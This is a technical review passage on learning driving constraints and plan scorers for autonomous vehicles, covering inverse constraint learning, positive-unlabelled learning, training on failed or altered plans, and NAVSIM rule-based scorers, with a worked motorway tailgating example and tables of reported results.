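Many sets of limits can fit the same demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them with the maximum entropy formula, but take the normalizing sum over only the plans that the limits allow. The rewards are fixed, so a limit can make the demonstrations more likely only by shrinking that sum. The best limit therefore rules out the plans with the greatest total probability without forbidding anything a demonstrator did.

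The table applies this to the motorway plans, again with delay as the only cost.

| Plan | Cost | Probability without limits | Probability if C is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the driver's plan | 2 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| B, slightly closer and faster | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| C, tailgating | 0 | 0.67 | – |
| D, stopping in a live lane | 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the log contains both A and B, the method forbids C first. Forbidding D as well would remove less than a millionth of the remaining probability, so the method still allows D. A driver with this objective would hardly ever stop in a live lane, so the absence of such stops is no evidence of a rule against them. Scobee and Sastry saw the same effect in a simulated grid, where their method missed a real ban on a move away from the agent's goal.

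The method also needs a stopping rule. If it could forbid any combination of states and actions, the best choice would be to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated, the opposite of FLoRA's empty rules. Scobee and Sastry instead add one simple constraint at a time. After each addition, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the demonstrations. They stop when the next constraint would reduce this divergence by no more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1. The method inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations.

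In the example, forbidding C reduces the divergence by 1.09, far more than the threshold. But if the log contains only plan A, forbidding B then reduces it by another 1.31, so the method also forbids B, even though B is good driving. The stopping rule rejects only constraints that explain little, so it doesn't prevent this error when the log leaves out an attractive and acceptable plan.

Scobee and Sastry also avoided guessing the objective. They learned a reward from recordings of people walking across an empty floor, then put an obstacle on the floor and recorded 16 volunteers walking around it. The method found the obstacle, although it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three squares outside it. Recordings from a road before and after its speed limit changed would allow a similar comparison for cars. The approach can't be used for limits that drivers have always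 respected, such as not hitting people, because there are no recordings of driving from before those limits applied.

The method can find a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, so a single careless driver can hide a limit that everyone else respects. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) uses maximum causal entropy to extend the method to actions with uncertain outcomes. Its algorithm also estimates how much risk the expert tolerates.

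### Learning a limit and a policy in turn

Adding constraints from a list is impractical when a limit can depend on many continuous measurements at once. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) uses a neural network for the limit and alternates between two steps. In the first, reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much of the known reward as it can within the current limit. In the second, the network learns to separate the policy's behaviour from the expert's. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) writes the second step as

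ĉ = argmax [J(policy, c) − J(expert, c)],

where J is the total of the constraint cost c along the way. If the known reward is for speed, the first policy drives much too fast. The network assigns a high cost to such speeds, the next policy avoids them, and the process repeats until the policy behaves like the expert.

Here, as in guided cost learning, the expert's demonstrations are contrasted with the policy's own behavior, and the same difficulty appears as the policy improves. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, note that once the policy and the expert visit the same states, training pushes the cost of those states both up and down. This slows training and can lead the network to forbid things the expert did.

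A learned limit can also cover more than the harm itself. A car doing 20 m/s, 10 m behind a stationary lorry, hasn't crashed yet, but it would need 25 m to stop even if it braked hard, at 8 m/s². Good drivers avoid that position as reliably as they avoid the crash, so their recordings don't distinguish the two. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) uses the technical name for this larger region, which contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. Excluding the whole region helps a planner that looks only four seconds ahead. But the region depends on how well the vehicle brakes, so a limit learned from lorries would be too strict for cars.

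### The highD benchmark

Liu and colleagues built the main driving test for ICRL from highD, a collection of vehicle movements on German motorways. They divided the recordings into 3,041 scenarios. In each, the learned policy controls one car while the others follow their recorded paths. One version of the test limits the car to 40 m/s, and another requires it to keep at least 20 m from other vehicles.

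The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which each policy broke the limit, and the average reward it collected before any violation.

| Method | How it learns the limit | Speed: violations | Speed: reward | Distance: violations | Distance: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | A classifier that adds a penalty to the reward | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| BC2L | A classifier that separates expert and policy | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
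| MECL | Maximum entropy, with one estimate of the limit | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | Maximum entropy, with a distribution over limits | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

GACL broke the limits least often but drove badly, earning very low rewards. VICRL, which Liu and colleagues developed, offered the best compromise but still broke the speed limit in about a quarter of runs and the distance limit in almost a third. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods on both tests.

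These results don't show that ICRL can find the limits that people observe. Nobody knows exactly what those limits are, so Liu and colleagues chose limits themselves and trained artificial experts to respect them. The demonstrations came from these experts, although the traffic around them was real. The limits are also so lenient that a policy could pass both tests and still tailgate. At 40 m/s (144 km/h), a distance of 20 m is a time gap of half a second, the same as in plan C.

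*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examined the limits on distance between cars that several methods learned from highD. All of the methods sensibly required longer distances at higher speeds. But the required gaps were about 3 to 4.5 seconds, measured between the centres of the cars, and a planner that enforced them would reject much ordinary motorway driving. The methods seem to have learned the gaps that drivers in the demonstrations usually kept, which are longer than safety requires.

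### Lane-following with a simpler loop

Standard ICRL is slow because its first step has to solve a constrained problem, which is itself a loop. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes a method that subtracts the learned cost from the known reward and then trains an ordinary policy:

max over c, min over policies of J(expert, r − c) − J(policy, r − c).

For a broad class of constraint functions, this is equivalent to the original problem. The experiments used Duckietown, a small-scale environment for teaching robots to drive. The known reward was for speed, and the unstated rule was to stay in the right-hand lane. The expert was a simple steering program with access to the lane's exact position.

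On the larger of two tracks, the car spent nearly twice as long in the correct lane when trained with the learned cost as when trained on the speed reward alone. Two other policies, one trained with a hand-designed reward and one with ordinary IRL, kept to the lane better but hardly moved forward. Including the speed reward in training therefore helped, even though speed was only part of the objective. Because of the simplification, however, the learned cost is only a finite penalty subtracted from the speed reward, so the car can still accept the penalty to go faster. The researchers also ran the best policy on a real robot, which completed a few turns of the track without any special preparation for the change from simulation.

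### Results from 2025 and 2026

*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns limits from drone recordings of real drivers and tests them on junctions, roundabouts and motorways. The method learns a cost φ for each small change in a car's position and motion, and forbids changes with φ above 0.05. The paper reports that the resulting plans never broke the learned limit. This is weak evidence that the limit is right, because the planner enforces the same limit that the test measures.

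The training formula in *DRIVE* also has a familiar flaw. Geng and colleagues start from a probability proportional to exp(−φ), but then treat its normalising total as a constant. Training then only has to make φ as small as possible on the demonstrations, so setting φ to zero everywhere is optimal even though it forbids nothing.

Hu and colleagues' review describes "Lesson Learning", a 2025 framework that draws on a more informative source of limits. It refines safety constraints when the user takes over from the car. Hu and colleagues give no results for it, but a takeover is at least a sign that someone found the driving unacceptable.

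The newest method returns to the argument about cheaper plans. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, combine it with a second clue, which is that an expert who would gain by going further but doesn't must be at a limit. If the limit is c ≤ 0, and one ignores the vehicle's physics, the expert's behaviour satisfies

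slope of the reward = λ × slope of c, with λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0.

λ measures how strongly the limit constrains the expert. It can be positive only where c = 0, meaning the expert is exactly at the limit, so a driver who holds exactly 30 m/s despite a reward for going faster reveals a speed limit.

For the first clue, Zhang and colleagues learn a model of the vehicle's motion from the demonstrations, slightly change the expert's actions and simulate the results. They keep a changed motion if its reward, including an estimate of the reward available after the simulation ends, is higher than the expert's. Without that estimate, a car could appear to do better by speeding towards a wall that it reaches just after the simulation ends. Training then raises the average learned cost along each motion they keep. This can also penalise harmless moments, because a motion may break the limit at only one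 moment.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden regions averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.43, even though it also received examples that might break the limits. In five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the new limits committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues prove that any motion that scores better than the expert's must break a limit. The proof assumes that the expert is perfectly optimal and that the reward and the model of motion are exact, which they don't expect in practice. They haven't tested the method on driving, where an exact reward would be the hardest of these conditions to meet.

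### Treating unchosen plans as unlabelled

The methods above mostly treat an attractive plan as bad if the driver didn't take it. Positive-unlabelled learning makes the more cautious assumption that some of these plans are good and some are bad. It trains a classifier on examples known to be good and an unlabelled set, using an estimate of the share of good examples in the unlabelled set.

Let D be the classifier's probability that a plan is good, and η the share of good plans among the unlabelled ones. Calling a plan bad incurs a loss of −log(1 − D), which is large if D is high. The average of this loss over the unlabelled plans is a mixture, so

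(1 − η) × loss on bad plans = loss on unlabelled plans − η × loss on good plans.

Nobody has labelled the bad plans, but the right-hand side doesn't require them, because the demonstrations can stand in for the good plans. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, use this to train a reward. The full corrected loss is

η × average of −log D over demonstrations
+ average of −log(1 − D) over unlabelled plans
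− η × average of −log(1 − D) over demonstrations.

Suppose the generator proposes the four motorway plans equally often, so that η is 0.5, and good drivers choose A and B equally often. The table shows how strongly the loss pulls each plan towards "good" and "bad".

| Plan | Pull towards "good" | Pull towards "bad", uncorrected | Pull towards "bad", corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
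| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the correction, A and B settle at a probability of 0.5. With it, they approach 1, while C and D approach 0 either way. The correction therefore changes the cut-off. Given enough data, it doesn't change the order of the plans, because both versions depend only on how common a plan is among the demonstrations relative to the unlabelled plans.

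The correction fails if the demonstrations don't represent all the good plans. If the drivers had only chosen A, nothing would offset the pull on B towards "bad", and B would score 0, whatever the value of η. The pull on A towards "bad" would be 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so training could keep reducing the loss indefinitely by raising A's score. Xu and Denil prevent this by setting a minimum for the difference between the last two terms.

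Peng and Billard consider it unrealistic to assume that demonstrations are a fair sample of acceptable behaviour. They collect motions that earn more than the demonstrations and treat states in them as bad only if they are farther from anything demonstrated than a distance the designer chooses. With plan A as the only demonstration, a distance of 0.1 s in closeness would forbid both B and C, while 1 s would forbid only C. Peng and Billard acknowledge that choosing the distance can be tricky, and that with a distance of zero the method forbids nearly everything the expert didn't do.

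### What a wrong share does

Xu and Denil tested the corrected loss on a simulated walking robot and on a robot arm that had to lift or stack objects. They compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning, whose uncorrected loss treats everything the learner does as bad. With either loss, the walking robot did almost as well as the expert. With the corrected loss, the arm learned to lift faster and came close to the expert, and it stacked much better than with the uncorrected loss, though not perfectly.

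They found the reason by testing both classifiers on new expert demonstrations. As the robot improved, the uncorrected classifier increasingly rated these as failures, because it had learned to recognise the recordings in its training set. The corrected classifier kept rating the new demonstrations as successes.

These results depended on the assumed share. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The classifier rated everything as failure when the share was low and as success when it was high. The same happens in the motorway example. If the designer assumes that only 10% of the generator's plans are good, the scores of A and B settle at 0.2, and the scorer rejects all four plans. If the designer assumes 80% and sets the floor at zero, training can stop lowering the scores of C and D while they are still at 0.75, by the time A and B have reached 0.9. Tailgating and stopping in a live lane would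 then pass.

Xu and Denil chose the share by trial and error and kept it fixed, although it should rise as the robot improves. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also fixed it at 0.5 throughout. The closest application to driving seems to be *Image-based scene recognition for robot navigation considering traversable plants* (2021), in which a mobile robot learns which plants it can push through. The parts of the image that show where the robot has driven count as passable, and the rest are unlabeled.

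For a car's scorer, the share of plans that are good would vary by scene, since most plans may be fine on an empty road and very few at a crowded junction. Simple checks can put an upper bound on this share. For example, every good plan must pass a collision check, so the share of good plans can't exceed the share that passes. But the check also identifies the plans that fail, and the scorer can train on them directly as bad examples.

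## Adding examples of unacceptable plans

A scorer can also learn what to reject from driving labelled unacceptable. This removes much of the guesswork in maximum entropy IRL, which treats every plan the driver didn't choose as worse, and in positive-unlabelled learning, which must assume how many of those plans are good. But someone must still obtain the bad examples and decide what makes them bad. For this, researchers have used failed runs, altered recordings of good driving, simulators that check plans against written rules, and human judges.

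### Learning from failed runs

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum causal entropy IRL to learn from successful and failed runs together. The learner must still match the average features of the successful runs, but training also favours averages that differ from those of the failed runs. The resulting reward adds two weights for each feature, one from the successes and one from the failures. The second is

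w(failure) = (learner's average − failed runs' average) / λ,

where a smaller λ gives the failures more influence.

Shiarlis and colleagues point out that a learner can't tell from a failed run which part of it was wrong. Suppose that plan C, the tailgating plan from the motorway example, is the only failed run, and that the learner currently drives like plan A. Closeness gets a weight of (0 − 1.5)/λ, which is a sensible penalty. But delay gets (2 − 0)/λ, which is a bonus for driving slowly, because the tailgater also drove at the speed limit. With these weights alone, the best plan would be D, stopping in a live lane.

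The successful runs can cancel that bonus, because the learner must match their average features exactly but is only encouraged to differ from the failures. If both kinds of run start from the same situations, this requirement already determines the learner's average features, so the failures can't change how a fully trained learner drives there. They can still speed up training, and they may change how the reward ranks plans the learner doesn't choose.

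In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. Ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, whereas the version that also learned from failed runs assigned a low reward there. This version also did better from new starting positions, even when the failed runs hit the obstacle but still reached the target. It still did better with successful runs from 2,000 starting positions and failed runs from only five.

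For a more realistic test, Shiarlis and colleagues recorded an expert steering a robot around a person 47 times. For safety, they used a simulator to produce 59 failures, deliberately making the robot run into people, follow them or stand next to them. Learning from both sets again reproduced the good behaviour better than ordinary IRL did, but it was no better at avoiding the bad behaviour, which suggests that good examples were enough to teach avoidance here. The true reward was unknown, so the test used rewards that ordinary IRL had learned from the same recordings.

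Lee, Choi and Oh (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, object that a failed run may contain desirable behaviour. They instead give each demonstrator a proficiency, from 1 for an expert to −1 for someone who pursues the exact opposite of the expert's reward. When the method estimates the reward, it multiplies the usual similarity between two examples by

cos(π/2 × difference in proficiency).

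The factor is 1 for two experts, 0 for an expert and someone with zero proficiency, and −1 for an expert and their complete opposite. Situations that the opposite seeks therefore get a low reward.

In a simulated grid, learning from 160 demonstrations, 30% of them negative, gave a smaller shortfall from the best possible behaviour than learning from 320 positive ones (0.12 against 0.17). But with only ten demonstrations, making half of them negative increased the shortfall from 0.66 to 0.79. The negative examples also came from an artificial agent that maximised the reversed reward, as the method assumes, which bad drivers seldom do. A tailgater wants to arrive sooner, while a driver who pursued the opposite of the weights (6, 1) would stop in the live lane, the worst of the four plans under those weights.

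Good and bad runs also share many moments, such as driving straight before a bend. In *MixGAIL*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020) found that pulling a policy towards the good runs while pushing it away from the bad ones could make training unstable. Their method trains the usual classifier of generative adversarial imitation learning on good runs only, then adds a bonus for situations closer to the good recordings than to the bad ones. In the version that worked best, the bonus shrinks during training.

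In a racing simulator, the new method reached 95% of the expert's performance after 2.65 million steps, using roughly equal amounts of good and bad driving. The standard method needed 3.66 million steps with the same total amount of data, all good driving. On a small radio-controlled car, the new method reached 97% of the expert's performance and the standard method reached 80%, averaged over four trials.

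However, the bonus's measure of closeness may not suit roads. The bonus uses the root-mean-square distance to all the recordings in each group. Suppose good driving stays in the centre of the lane, and crashes happen equally often 2 m to the left and 2 m to the right. By this measure, a car at the right-hand crash site is 2 m from the good driving but 2.8 m from the crashes, because half of them happened 4 m away on the left. The bonus would count that position as closer to good driving than to the crashes.

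### Turning good driving into bad examples

Real crashes are rare and nobody wants to stage them, so engineers often alter recordings of good driving instead. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) made an early and influential attempt in *ChauffeurNet*, after finding that plain imitation couldn't handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. Their remedy, according to Waymo's *Learning to drive beyond pure imitation* (2018), was to "simulate the bad rather than just imitate the good".

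ChauffeurNet shifted the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original one. Some of the altered paths hit other road users or left the road. Training then penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users or the area beyond the road. Without the altered paths, the collision penalty would soon have stopped affecting training, because good drivers don't collide and the network quickly learns to predict roughly what they did. Adversarial IRL similarly loses its contrast between good and bad driving as its policy gets better at imitating the demonstrations.

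The altered paths are still targets for imitation, so the network could learn to swerve. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues gave these paths a tenth of the usual weight. They also tried reducing the influence of imitation overall, either by halving its weight or by ignoring it for a random half of the examples (imitation dropout). The table shows how each version did in 20 simulated approaches to a parked car and 20 attempts to recover from a bad position before a bend.

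| Version | Collisions with the parked car | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half | None |
| With altered paths | About half | Half |
| With altered paths and penalties | About half | Half |
| The same, imitation at half weight | About half | All |
| The same, imitation dropout | 10% | All |

The altered paths helped the car recover, but even with the penalties they did not noticeably reduce collisions with the parked car until imitation dropout was added. When the car came up behind a much slower one, however, the version with dropout did worse than the version with half-weight imitation, twice grazing the edge of the road while trying to pass. These tests are small, and in some of the approaches to the parked car, no driver could have avoided it.

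*Judge, Then Drive* (2026) applies the idea on a much larger scale, making about 10.9 million altered plans from 1.06 million recorded moments. It changes the car's speed, moves the car into neighbouring lanes, parking lanes or pavements, or forces a collision, then gives a model these flawed plans to improve. A forced collision is plainly bad, but a change of speed may not be, since driving slightly faster than in plan A can produce plan B. To label such plans reliably, someone has to check what each one leads to.

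### Plans that only just pass or fail

Li, Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September 2026, check their altered plans in simulation and place them close to the point where a rule is broken. They work with NAVSIM, whose current score is

(no collision × on the road × right direction × obeys lights) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × smoothness + 2 × consistency) / 16.

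Breaking any of the four rules in the first bracket can reduce the whole score to zero, so two plans a few centimetres apart can get opposite labels. A competent planner proposes few plans near the boundary between the two labels.

One set of altered plans moves the human path sideways towards the edge of the road. The shift grows over the first 10 m, so the car still starts from its real position. If the human driver stayed 2 m from the edge, the targets are one plan that stays 0.6 m inside it and three that cross it by 0.2, 0.5 and 1 m. The other set keeps the human path but moves the car further along it, towards the vehicle in front. One plan stops 0.5 m short of that vehicle's bumper, and three overlap it by 0.2, 0.6 and 1 m.

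To find each plan, the method tries a range of shifts, simulates how the car would follow them, and keeps the smallest shift that reaches the target. The simulation matters because the car's controller can smooth away a deviation of a few centimetres. The method also skips scenes in which the altered plan would have to be longer than any plan the planner proposes. The simulator then labels the plans.

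The scorer consists of nine small networks, each predicting one part of the NAVSIM score. It trains on these plans and the planner's own proposals, but in the tests it chooses only among the proposals. Li, Zhang and colleagues attached it to two existing planners, DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser, without changing either. They also trained a version that replaced the designed plans with the same number of randomly sampled ones, about 437,000.

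| How the plan was chosen | DiffusionDrive | MeanFuser |
|---|---|---|
| By the planner itself | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Scorer trained on the planner's proposals | 89.71 | 90.12 |
| Same, plus random plans | 89.72 | 90.22 |
| Same, plus designed plans | 90.05 | 90.41 |
| Best proposal in each scene | 95.87 | 94.33 |

Adding a scorer produced most of the improvement, about 1.4 points with DiffusionDrive and 0.6 with MeanFuser. The designed plans added another 0.34 and 0.29 points, respectively. Random plans made no difference with DiffusionDrive, so the benefit there came from where the designed plans lay, not from having more data. With MeanFuser, random plans achieved about a third of the designed plans' gain. The best version closed only 6% to 7% of the gap between the plain scorer and the best available choice.

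With MeanFuser, the designed plans cut the share of scenes in which the chosen plan failed the collision or road-boundary check from 3.70% to 3.35%, or about 40 of 12,146 scenes. Nearly all of the improvement came from staying on the road. Road-boundary failures fell from 2.05% to 1.73%, while collision failures fell only from 1.70% to 1.65%. Both planners scored slightly lower on progress and lane keeping. With DiffusionDrive, for example, progress fell from 88.15 to 87.96 and lane keeping from 96.33 to 96.20.

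Each type of plan mainly improved the check it was designed for. Sideways shifts alone gave the full improvement in staying on the road, and forward shifts alone gave about the full improvement in avoiding collisions. An engineer can therefore use this method to fix a particular weakness if a rule for it already exists. Because the networks predict whether a plan breaks each rule, they could also supply the cut-off that maximum entropy IRL lacks. But Li, Zhang and colleagues use the scores only to rank plans, so their system still picks one when every proposal is bad.

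### Pushing a planner away from nearby failures

Bad examples can also train the part of the system that generates plans. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, published in November 2026, introduces NegWAM, a method for a model that predicts future camera images and the car's motion together. For each training scene, the method searches a library of about 16,000 plans for those that stay within 1 m of the human path on average and score zero in the simulator. It then drops any within 0.3 m of the human path, which leaves at least one usable bad example in 85.8% of the training scenes.

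These failures have two uses. The first is a penalty for predicting a path close to a failure,

max(0, 0.9 × a − d),

where a is the distance from the failure to the human path and d is its distance from the model's prediction. For a failure 0.8 m from the human path, the penalty disappears once the prediction is at least 0.72 m away. Copying the human exactly therefore costs nothing, and the penalty doesn't conflict with imitation.

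The model also learns from the failures to score the human plan above them. This scoring uses the same exponential formula as maximum entropy IRL, but compares the human plan only with plans that the simulator marked as failures. Plan B would be in the comparison only if it broke a rule, so training wouldn't lower its score just because the driver chose plan A. The planner uses this scoring only in training.

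On a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes called navhard, the original model scored 37.7. More training without failures raised this to 38.2. Adding the distance penalty gave 39.1, adding the ranking gave 38.8, and using both gave 40.4. The benchmark has no separate scenes for choosing settings, so the researchers reported results for several settings on the test scenes. The 40.4 was the highest of these results, and the lowest was 39.0, still above the 38.2 from training without failures.

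The model also drove in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images, without any training there. Its overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6, but only because its score in easy scenes rose from 64.0 to 81.7. Scores fell from 16.1 to 15.8 in medium scenes, from 16.1 to 14.2 in hard ones, and from 12.6 to 10.8 in extreme ones. Failures found near good human paths apparently don't prepare a planner for scenes with aggressive vehicles, where avoiding bad plans matters most.

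Training that concentrates on danger can also make a planner too cautious. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians stepping out from behind a vehicle into reconstructed street scenes and used a hand-written driver to demonstrate the right response. They paired each scene with a copy without the pedestrian. Over five rounds of training, one planner's collision-free rate rose from 0.390 to 0.765, and unnecessary braking in the paired scenes never exceeded 1.3%. When they removed the paired scenes from training, the collision-free rate rose to 0.944, but only because the planner braked indiscriminately. An objective that learns only from danger can thus reject too many plans and be as useless as one that learns only from good driving and rejects too few.

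### Scorers trained on a simulator's rules

If a simulator can label any plan, a scorer may not need demonstrations at all. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, tested this with a planner called ZTRS. It chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 plans, and during training the NAVSIM rules score every plan on the list in every scene. Training then changes the planner's parameters in the direction

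Σ (score of the plan) × (gradient of its probability), summed over the list,

after rescaling the scores so that they average zero. Plans with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. If both A and B score well, training favours both at first, whichever one the driver chose.

ZTRS is never trained on what the human driver did in a particular scene. But Li, Chang and colleagues made its list of available plans by grouping similar motions in the nuPlan recordings, so human driving still determines what those plans look like.

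On the difficult navhard scenes, ZTRS scored 45.5, compared with 41.7 for a similar scorer that had the same type of image network and was trained with human demonstrations. ZTRS reached 45.5 only when it chose from half the list during the test; with the full list, it scored 43.4. In HUGSIM, ZTRS scored 32.9 according to the paper's table (the text gives 28.9), and the scorer trained with demonstrations scored 28.2. The table shows ZTRS ahead at every level of difficulty, including hard scenes (21.1 against 16.2).

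In ordinary scenes, training on demonstrations still worked slightly better. A version of ZTRS trained to imitate people scored 86.2, and the version trained on rules scored 85.3. A version trained to copy the single plan with the highest rule score scored only 76.7. Many plans in a scene can score highly, so treating one as the only right answer causes the same problem as treating the driver's choice that way.

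Li, Chang and colleagues also tested which rules ZTRS needs. With safety rules alone, it rarely collided, but its progress score was only 63.3 and its overall score 72.0. Adding a reward for progress raised the progress score to 83.8 and the overall score to 82.4. Adding comfort as well raised the overall score to 85.3. Safety rules alone are therefore not enough to define acceptable driving, because they don't rule out driving much too slowly.

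*IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward network to predict eight of the nine parts of NAVSIM's score, by minimising the difference between its predictions and the simulator's results. The network is a fast substitute for the simulator, and its objective is the one that NAVSIM's designers wrote. Despite its name, then, the system doesn't infer a reward from human driving, at least in the usual sense. The planner does first learn by imitating human driving, and some of the plans used to train the reward network come from groups of similar human motions. Further training with the learned reward raised the planner's score on navhard's real scenes from 74.4 to 74.9.

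### What written rules leave out

A scorer trained on rules doesn't learn to penalize bad driving that the rules miss. NAVSIM's nine measures include time to collision but not time gap. If a car follows another half a second behind at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, so the tailgating in plan C could pass every check and score higher on progress than plan A. Good drivers keep longer gaps, so recordings of them provide evidence against tailgating, but a scorer that learns only from the rules doesn't use that evidence.

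The rules also bring back the hand-set weights that demonstrations were meant to replace. In the methods above, a planner learns the trade-offs in those weights and is then scored with the same weights, so a high score can't show that the weights are right. Closed-loop tests such as HUGSIM are somewhat more independent, but they too score collisions, road boundaries, time to collision and comfort.

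Unusual situations cause other problems. Xu and colleagues point out that a collision check needs the position and future motion of every object, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds. Rules usually penalise a car heavily for leaving the road, yet a careful driver may put two wheels off it to avoid an emergency. When a scooter falls over in front of the car, comfort should matter much less than usual.

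*DriveJudge* (2026) is a collection of plans that people have labelled reasonable or unreasonable. Two of its examples show how much can depend on context. In one, labelled reasonable, the car crosses a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck. In the other, labelled unreasonable, it stays too long in the oncoming lane. A ban on crossing the line would reject both plans. An engineer could add an exception for obstructions and a time limit, but would then have to choose the limit and foresee other exceptions.

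### Human judgements of alternative plans

People can judge a plan without first writing down the rule it breaks. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi et al., 2021) collected such judgements for 92 traffic scenarios. Several annotators compared pairs of different ways to drive through each scenario and said which they preferred. The researchers then compared rules they had written by hand, without using these data, with models trained on the annotators' answers. This tests whether the rules agree with people's judgements, which is only assumed when a model is trained on a simulator's labels.

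But comparisons don't provide a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable plans. An annotator who prefers C to D may think both are unacceptable, and one who prefers A to B may be happy with either. *DriveJudge* excludes the second case by taking an existing set of human choices between pairs of plans and manually removing the pairs in which both plans were equally reasonable, because forcing a choice there adds noise. The remaining pairs give a clearer test of whether a scorer can detect a real difference in quality. But they can't show whether it would wrongly reject a plan like B, and its agreement with people is likely to be higher on these pairs than in ordinary driving.

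Marks on an absolute scale, such as those in Waymo's collection of 4,021 difficult scenes, avoid the problem because they include a pass mark. Xu and colleagues published the marks for the 479 validation scenes and kept back those for the test scenes to score competition entries. The 2,037 training scenes have no marks. At three plans per scene, the public marks cover about 1,400 plans, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues used a simulator to label 437,000 designed plans. Human marks have therefore been used mainly to test planners. The competition score measures how closely a planner's path matches the rated ones, so a good plan that resembles none of the three could still score badly.

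Human judgement takes less effort to collect from takeovers, because test drivers produce them anyway. Two recent methods use takeovers for training. *Negative-Aware Planning* describes TakeAD as turning expert takeovers into preferences between plans, and according to Luo and colleagues, TakeVLA uses takeovers to update a driving model repeatedly. A takeover gives more information than a failed run because it shows roughly when the driving became unacceptable and what a person did instead in the same situation.

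A safety driver's takeover is an imperfect label for a bad plan, because test rules or the driver's caution can prompt one, as in Motional's road tests. A scorer trained to treat every takeover as a sign of a bad plan would learn those rules and that caution along with the car's mistakes. The absence of a takeover is also weak evidence that a plan was good, because a safety driver may let the car do something they would never choose to do themselves.

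## What inverse reinforcement learning has shown about driving styles

Bad examples and written rules can teach a scorer to reject tailgating and stopping in a live lane, but they don't determine which of two good plans, A or B, it should prefer. Drivers differ in such choices, and researchers have used IRL to learn the differences. A driving style here means a driver's stable way of trading off speed, comfort, distance and effort.

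### How a style becomes a set of weights

In the motorway example, one number determines a driver's style, the ratio of the weight on closeness to the weight on delay. A driver whose ratio is above 5 prefers plan A, which keeps the full gap. A driver with a ratio between 0.77 and 5 prefers plan B, which is slightly closer and faster, and one with a ratio below 0.77 prefers plan C. A habitual tailgater and a careful driver can therefore have the same kind of objective and differ only in how much speed they would give up for an extra second of gap.

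Comparing drivers' styles requires comparing the ratios of their weights, because the overall size of the weights reflects only how consistently a driver picks the best plan. For example, weights of (6, 1) and (12, 2) describe the same style.

### Good and bad styles on a simulated motorway

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng tested whether IRL could copy very different driving styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other traffic, and the driver could only choose among three lanes and the ground on either side of the road. Fifteen features recorded which of these five positions the car occupied and how many car lengths away the nearest car in its lane was. They ran their margin method for 30 rounds, then picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

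| Style | Time in collision, human | Time in collision, learned | Learned weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Keep to the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

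The learned policies reproduced the crashes about as closely as they reproduced the careful driving. The weights on collision also make sense, since they are positive for the two drivers who wanted to hit cars and close to zero for the one who ignored cars.

Other weights match the driver's intentions less well. In the first style, the driver meant to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, but the two lanes got almost the same weight (0.0078 and 0.0077). In the fourth, the driver spent 71% of the time off the road on the right, yet that position got a slightly lower weight than the right lane (0.056 versus 0.059). The method's guarantee covers the learned driving but not the weights, so these mismatches don't contradict it.

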